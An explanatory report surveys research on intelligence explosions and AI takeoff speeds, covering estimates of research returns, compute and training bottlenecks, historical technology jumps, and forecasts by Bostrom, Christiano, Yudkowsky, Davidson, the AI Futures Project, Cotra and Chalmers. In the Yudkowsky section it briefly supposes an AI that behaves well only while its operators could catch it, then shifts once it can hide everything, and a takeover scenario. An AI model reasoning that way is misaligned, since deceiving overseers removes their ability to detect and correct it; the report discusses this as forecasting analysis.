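*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the growth exponent, which this report calls *p*. This exponent and the research returns cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the research returns are 1.4 and the growth exponent is 1.2.

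If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 11 percent less time when *r* is 1.2, and about 35 percent more when *r* is 0.7. These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| Research returns *r* | Length of the second doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
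| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Even if *r* is below 1, progress could still speed up for a while. Suppose full automation suddenly cuts the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one, and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, and the seventh takes about six months again. By then, software has become 128 times as efficient in 20 months, which would have taken 42 months at the old pace. Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

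### What past research suggests

To estimate *r*, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if progress has been steady, because then the extra effort must have exactly offset ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, *r* is 1. If efficiency rises ninefold while effort triples, *r* is 2.

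In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get about 1 this way. They use estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds a year, while the leading labs' staff and computing power for experiments both roughly triple. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52), with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

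Tadepalli compares this with four earlier studies: Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought, a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Study | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
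| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

The figures for language models are the most relevant, but they depend on how fast the labs' software is improving, which outsiders don't know well. Tadepalli pools four estimates. One, based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which by itself would give an *r* of about 1.4. Another excludes improvements that depend on scale and implies growth of only 9 percent a year, which would give an *r* of about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year, which would raise their own figure for *r* from 1 to about 2.1.

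Tadepalli finds that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, compared with 24 percent for knowing everything else in the calculation.

Research effort is hard to measure too. Published staff numbers include people who do no research and leave out AI's work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than staff numbers, *r* is lower than it looks.

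Software can also improve in ways other than efficiency, which could make *r* higher. According to Forethought, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 allows for these improvements too.

A more basic problem is that labs hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, whereas the software loop would add only researchers. If some of the past progress came from running more and larger experiments, dividing all of it by the growth in staff overstates how much the extra researchers contributed.

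### When people still do part of the research

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by becoming more efficient at tasks it can already do or by learning new ones, and the loop needs both. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

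Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent of them. Whether the software loop keeps accelerating therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that pace from METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks. By this calculation, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, which is more than fast enough. The returns to capability also have to exceed 1, and Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear measures of success, and AI may be slower to take over vaguer parts of research, such as choosing which questions to study.

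Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it only reflects the spread of the published estimates. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it assumes that AI never takes over research completely.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises that score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that gain doubles research effort, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15 percent.

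Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a compound gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

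But this conclusion depends on *r*. If *r* were 2, each point would need to add only about 8 percent, and the staff's estimate would be enough. After METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, Davidson also concluded that capability gains were adding much more research labour than he had thought.

### Waiting for experiments

Researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing power as before.

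Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. With equal weights, it is

R = (½L^s + ½E^s)^(1/s)

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is labour and *E* is the computing power for experiments. All three start at 1. The substitution parameter *s* describes how well labour can replace computing power. If *s* is 1, either can replace the other completely. If *s* is negative, L^s shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research effort can never exceed (½)^(1/s) while *E* stays at 1. This limit is 2 if *s* is −1, and 32 if *s* is −0.2.

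| Substitution parameter *s* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| −0.2 | 2.8-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0 (as a limit) | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | no limit |

Everyone accepts that AI researchers would need chips for experiments, so the dispute is over how much that need would limit the pace of research. At −1, a vast artificial workforce would barely change the pace, while at −0.2 a large enough one could still do a decade's work in a year.

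The need for experiments also weakens the loop well before research reaches its limit. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a 1% increase in labour at first raises research effort by only about 0.5%. Growth then accelerates only if *r*, which here measures the returns to labour and experiments together, exceeds 2 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies spend efficiently, each input's share of spending measures how much a small percentage increase in that input would add. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. By that measure, *r* would have to exceed 3.

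One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, labour and experiments grow together, the limit disappears, and *r* once again only has to exceed 1. AI researchers could also check their code more carefully before a test and stop unpromising tests early.

This reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the training run for the company's best model. If each experiment uses, say, a tenth of the company's chips for a month, the company can't run more than ten a month without getting more chips, however good its software becomes.

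In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. If labs readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, each can probably replace the other. Tadepalli reports that their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's findings inconclusive because the data are poor and it's unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as the labs' best models do. The paper suggests that a lab could settle the question by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper way would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

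There is now a little evidence from inside a lab. Davidson points out that progress at Anthropic became roughly twice as fast without faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. This is hard to reconcile with a parameter near −1, which would mean that even unlimited labour could only double the pace. But Davidson finds a milder bottleneck more plausible, which would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Anthropic's experience so far doesn't test that.

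### Waiting for a new system to train

The standard model also leaves out the time it takes to train each new system, about three months by Forethought's estimate.

At first this may not matter much. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, it takes over two years for the doubling time to fall to three months. After that, software efficiency would, according to the equation, double more than once during a single training run. But the AIs doing the research would still be those trained before the run, so actual growth would be slower than the equation predicts.

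A company that uses better software to double its training efficiency can train an equally capable system in half the time or a more capable one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If it always chooses the more capable system, training never gets shorter.

Making an existing model run on less compute doesn't involve this wait. Tadepalli argues that this kind of efficiency matters most for the loop because it determines how much AI labour the chips can supply.

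However, these quick gains may run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code using a chip at 50 percent efficiency can improve only twofold. Speeding up one part of a process also helps less and less. If two steps of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" as AI exhausts the gains in the parts of the work it does best.

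In a test that METR published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The task was narrow, and newer agents might do better, but the result suggests that running the same agents for longer is no substitute for using better ones.

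### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

There may be another reason why software can't keep improving without more chips. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without certain innovations, and extrapolated the results to the scale of leading systems. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of only about 2.6.

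So algorithms may have seemed to improve quickly partly because companies kept training larger systems. Many of the same ideas would have achieved much less with a fixed amount of computing power, and a company in a software loop might have the same problem.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* times *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. They replace it with

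capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose *T* stays at 1,000. Raising *A* from 500 to 1,000 doubles capability, from 500,000 to a million. Raising *A* to 2,000 then achieves nothing until the company gets more computing power. In this case the loop stops completely, even if AI researchers keep inventing better algorithms.

However, labs may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were building large systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab with limited computing power has little reason to look for algorithms it can't use, and no way to test them. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed number of chips, they might look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic labs already do.

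Nobody knows how quickly the leading labs' algorithms would improve if their computing power stopped growing. The labs have never had to stop increasing it, so there is little evidence from history. After METR's report, Davidson still considered it possible that algorithms would improve much more slowly without larger training runs.

### If the supply of chips keeps growing

A real company probably wouldn't be limited to a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in more money, which pays for more chips. The software loop could therefore be too weak to accelerate by itself but strong enough when combined with other loops.

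*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop does.

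In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, growth became singular within six years when software research was fully automated and the other sectors were only 5 percent automated. Human bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

This makes acceleration more likely than estimates of *r* alone suggest, but also delays it, because a company has to wait for new chips and the data centres to house them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

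## How long would a takeoff take, and would it be sudden?

Most recent forecasts estimate that a takeoff would last between a few months and several years, though forecasters define its start and end differently. They also disagree about how much warning people would get. Some expect AI to transform the economy before a takeoff reaches its fastest stage. Others think life could look fairly normal until one system suddenly became far more capable than anything before it.

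### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's three classes, which run from minutes for the fastest takeoffs to centuries for the slowest, measure the time from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, gives his formula for how fast a machine would improve in between:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

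Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each gain in intelligence takes.

The formula is true by definition, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change. Suppose AI does all the work of improving itself, and optimization power doubles whenever intelligence doubles. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, and linearly if recalcitrance doubles too. If recalcitrance halves instead, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

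Bostrom expected optimization power to rise because a human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and would eventually do most of the work of improving itself. He called the point where this begins the crossover. He also thought recalcitrance might be low, because one missing insight might arrive when everything else was ready, the AI might quickly read the whole internet, or its owners might buy far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one.

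The guide expresses doubt, partly because human-level AI might still be a long way from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the company's next improvements arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that writes code saves its developers much more time, but it reaches the crossover only once it does most of their work.

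A commenter also asked why an AI that could read so quickly wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This was a good objection, because companies now train language models on vast amounts of online text using some of the world's largest computing clusters. A new human-level system would probably have already used up the easy gains from both.

Extra money might also help less than Bostrom expected. The guide gives the example of renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply in the early 1980s but measures of technical progress barely responded.

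### Would weaker AI transform the world first?

Bostrom started his clock at human-level AI. Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds*, was more interested in what would happen before then.

Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. So if some AI could make the world economy grow by 3,000 percent a year, an earlier one should already have made it grow by 30 percent a year. He thought this pattern had a very good record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

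He answered several arguments for a sudden takeoff in the same way. If a powerful AI can improve itself, a weaker one can do so more slowly. If training a larger system produces a jump in ability, someone will probably have trained a slightly smaller one first.

Past accelerations in economic growth have mostly been slow by Paul Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts applied the same ratio to history, looking for times when output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output in prehistory are very rough. The industrial revolution didn't qualify, so a fast takeoff would be the first in about five thousand years.

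But a takeoff can pass Christiano's test for slowness and still take most people by surprise. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace people at everything and AI's output triples every year. If people always produce 100 units a year, the economy grows like this:

| Year | AI's output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
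| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in what people produce would take it past double, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. Yet the economy is growing at a normal 2 percent in year 1, and four years later it doubles within a year.

A takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test if AI's output grew much faster than threefold a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters don't take this extrapolation very seriously, because every other fast-growing technology industry has eventually slowed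 down. But if it held, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though investors could have watched revenue rise steadily for years.

### How often do technologies jump?

Christiano's argument relies on technology usually improving gradually. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected data on 38 trends, including ship size, building height and explosive power. It measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was a jump of 95 years.

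Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a jump of at least a hundred. However, many of these came from such patchy data that it was hard to say what the earlier trend had been. Only 12 trends, or 32 percent, had a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the past. Ten events caused all of them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
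| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
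| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is something like an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately lists big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share falls to 8 percent. Across AI Impacts' trends, large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14 percent of progress on average.

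Neither of the AI trends in the collection had a jump of even ten years. The best chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and helped start the modern AI boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

Some of the jumps happened because a gradually improving technology crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aeroplanes, which got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the 1,600 miles. When one did, in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Similarly, AI might get steadily better at most parts of research while people still had to do one essential part, then speed up the whole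 process once it learned that part too. An observer who tracked the separate skills could see this coming, just as someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump in crossing speed.

Whether an advance looks sudden also depends on the measure and the trend used for comparison. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of the ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warship sizes had been following. That curve pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Ships then stopped following it, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

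These figures are better evidence about sudden jumps than about fast takeoffs, since a takeoff could be a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Several technologies sped up in this way. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace thinks the new rate was a more basic change than the jump itself.

### Yudkowsky's replies

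*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes a debate about takeoff speeds that Christiano and Yudkowsky held on Discord on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky had also written a running commentary on Christiano's essay. He did not dispute that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but he denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's argument that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot on the graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. He pointed out that an hour before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, but it wasn't nearly as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aircraft, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. DeepMind's AlphaFold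 predicted the shapes of proteins fairly well, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods.

Yudkowsky thought an AI's behaviour could also change abruptly. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it if it didn't. A small improvement in its ability to deceive would remove that reason if it could then hide everything, and people would see a sudden change in what it did.

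He also thought society adopts new technology more slowly than Christiano had assumed. By 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay came from regulation and bureaucracy, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would barely help. Yudkowsky therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate while AI became more capable, until an AI was powerful enough to bypass human institutions. In his main scenario, everyone would then die within seconds, before the economy had ever grown by 30 percent in a year.

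This seriously weakens economic output as a warning sign. If regulators and cautious customers hold back AI's effects, ordinary growth doesn't show that AI is still weak. But that delay also makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test, because he and someone who expects no takeoff would predict the same economic figures until very late.

Their other main disagreement was about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. The two species are closely related, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the moon, which suggests that a small improvement in a brain can have enormous effects. Christiano answered that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for their ability to do science, and that a trait that isn't being selected for can change suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI companies deliberately make their systems more useful, so he expected usefulness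 to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small genetic change had still produced a brain that could master everything from flint axes to nuclear power stations, so some small design changes must bring a wide range of abilities all at once.

The history of language models fits Christiano's account better so far. Companies have sold a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and have earned billions of dollars from them well before reaching superintelligence. But these systems all come from roughly the same method, and Yudkowsky's argument would apply again if someone found a very different method. Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff by his economic test, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined.

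The answer affects how people should prepare. In a sudden takeoff, the first company to build a powerful AI would control what happened next, so the top priority would be for that company to have solved the technical problems in advance. In a gradual one, many companies and governments would be involved, and influencing their policies would matter more.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In January 2023, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* presented a mathematical model of the gradual view. The model ranks every AI, present or future, by the effective compute needed to train it. Davidson estimated that training an AI that could do all human jobs would take between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as training one that could do 20 percent of them, most likely around 10,000 times as much.

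A simplified calculation shows where Davidson's forecast of about three years came from. Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, mostly through higher spending and better algorithms. He expected spending to grow more slowly during a takeoff, but he also expected AI to roughly double the pace at which algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper. Together, these changes would raise growth in effective compute to about 20-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 10,000-fold in a little over three years. Tenfold growth would take only nine months and billionfold growth about seven years, so the length of the takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap.

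The full model has 16 main inputs and about 50 smaller ones. They include how much investors put in once AI becomes impressive, and how much the work AI can't yet do slows down everything else. Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of human-level AI, mainly because companies would suddenly have more than ten times as much labour for software research, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

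Davidson guessed that investors wouldn't fully recognize AI's potential until about 2034, which soon looked far too late. With his settings, the model gave a date of about 2040 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project reports that chips and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### AI 2027

Two years after Davidson's report, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI learns to do all the company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster, explained the reasoning behind this speed in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025).

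Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the length of a takeoff from the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Using 5 percent of its computing power, the company developing it could run 30 times as many of these AI coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. They then estimated how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and how much faster AI would make the work. They assumed that nobody used more computing power for training.

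| Milestone | How much AI speeds up software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5-fold | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25-fold | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250-fold | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000-fold | | April 2028 |

For example, people working without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. Working 25 times as fast would cut this to nine months, and working 250 times as fast would cut it to less than one month. Since the speed would rise from 25 to 250 times the human rate along the way, the step would take about four months.

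Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would go only about five times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run, and interpret the results.

The numbers in the table are much less precise than they look. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80 percent interval of 2.4 years to a million years for the step they estimated at 95 years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They later added that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there was too little evidence to do otherwise.

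The story also doesn't provide separate support for the calculation. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that changing the story's takeoff speed would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it was mostly an explanation of what the team already thought. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

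### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, to which both men belong, replaced these calculations with a single model that covers everything from current AI to superintelligence. It has three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusting for AI's growing help with research and for possible slowdowns in the supply of chips and staff.
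2. AI learns to do the rest of AI research. This depends on how much automated coding speeds up the work, how good AI's "research taste" already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Research taste means skill at choosing directions and experiments, and at learning from the results.
3. AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. The forecasters count an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

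By the third stage, better coding adds little, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments its AI could write. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually depend on research taste. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, and that progress produces AI with still better taste. Good ideas also become harder to find, but if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more chips.

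With Lifland's median settings, research taste doesn't improve quickly enough for the doublings to speed up, and each takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead. In the earlier AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about 26 months with the newer model's median settings and just over three months in the older model. The newer estimate is based on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other tasks, which may be a poor guide to something as hard to measure as research taste.

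The model also includes growth in computing power, so a company can still reach superintelligence fairly soon when taste alone isn't enough. With Lifland's settings, the model gives AI a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast. He thought that robots and automated chip factories, which the model leaves out, might make a substantial difference within a year or so, and that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

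Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for timelines. He thought disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

Kokotajlo also questioned the model's result that an early takeoff tends to be a fast one. The model produces this result because settings that make AI more helpful to researchers start the takeoff earlier and also make it faster. He suspected that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, since far more chips would have accumulated by then. Sandberg and Shulman had made much the same argument about hardware overhangs.

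### Comparing the clocks

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Radical superintelligence | Probably minutes to years |
| Christiano | World output begins a four-year doubling | World output first doubles in one year | At least four years if slow |
| Davidson, first part | AI could do 20% of jobs | AI could do all jobs | About 3 years |
| Davidson, second part | AI matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI far surpasses them | 1 to 12 months |
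| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI can do all coding at superhuman speed | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, with Lifland's settings | AI can do all of a company's coding | Superintelligence | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 years |

These definitions start takeoff at different points, so the durations they give may not be comparable. Kokotajlo and Lifland start timing when AI has mastered coding, but such an AI might still be worse than people at many other jobs. Bostrom would start only when AI had caught up at those jobs too, perhaps many months later, so the same takeoff would be shorter by his definition.

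### Years of progress per year

The forecaster Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring AI's effect on physical technology instead. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

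People who expect a fast takeoff predict little change for some months while AI improves its own software. The resulting AI would then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI has to automate factories and chip production before progress can accelerate, so large physical changes would be visible earlier. They still expect the world to become unrecognizable within years. A third group expects no takeoff. They think AI might make research modestly faster, or only keep it from slowing down as problems get harder.

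Cotra's measure avoids part of the problem Yudkowsky found with economic output, since a laboratory can invent a better battery long before factories make it in large numbers. But it isn't easy to apply, because fields that rely on computer simulation might speed up enormously while those that need long physical tests barely changed, and any average would depend on how the fields were weighted.

The measure shows why people with the same timelines can disagree so strongly about the danger. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rivals in AI. If technology advances at 1.2 times the old pace, that lead equals about seven months of ordinary progress. At 10 times the old pace it equals five years, and at 200 times it equals a century, which could be enough to defeat every rival. Slowing AI down would also help much more at 200 times the old pace, because each extra year would give people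 time to adjust to changes that would once have taken generations.

Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but aren't very worried about it, expect little or no takeoff afterwards. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since she notices that people with the shortest timelines often mean a milder kind of AI. One person might predict human-level AI next year and a five-year takeoff, while another predicts human-level AI in five years and a one-year takeoff, and both might expect superintelligence in the same year.

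## Why do some researchers reject the intelligence-explosion argument?

Most critics accept that AI can help build better AI, but they doubt that the improvements would keep coming fast enough to cause an explosion. Some expect progress to be closer to linear. Their objections refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Showing that an explosion is unlikely is harder, because most of the objections depend on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured well.

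### Chalmers's version

In 2010 Chalmers broke Good's argument into steps so that critics could say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than anyone, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
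2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if the takeoff were soft.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from creating intelligent systems they are able to create. A nuclear war might do this, governments might ban the research, or AI+ might decide that building a successor wasn't in its own interest. Chalmers thought unwillingness was the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed the argument at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because another country might then build it first.

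The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define his terms and that "absent defeaters" excluded any possible obstacle. Chalmers addressed most of this in the published paper, where he defined his terms. If AI+ isn't intelligent enough to design something much better, that doesn't count as a defeater, and the argument fails. However, he conceded that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a missing ability. If AI ran out of chips for its experiments, his conclusion might still be technically true even though no explosion happened.

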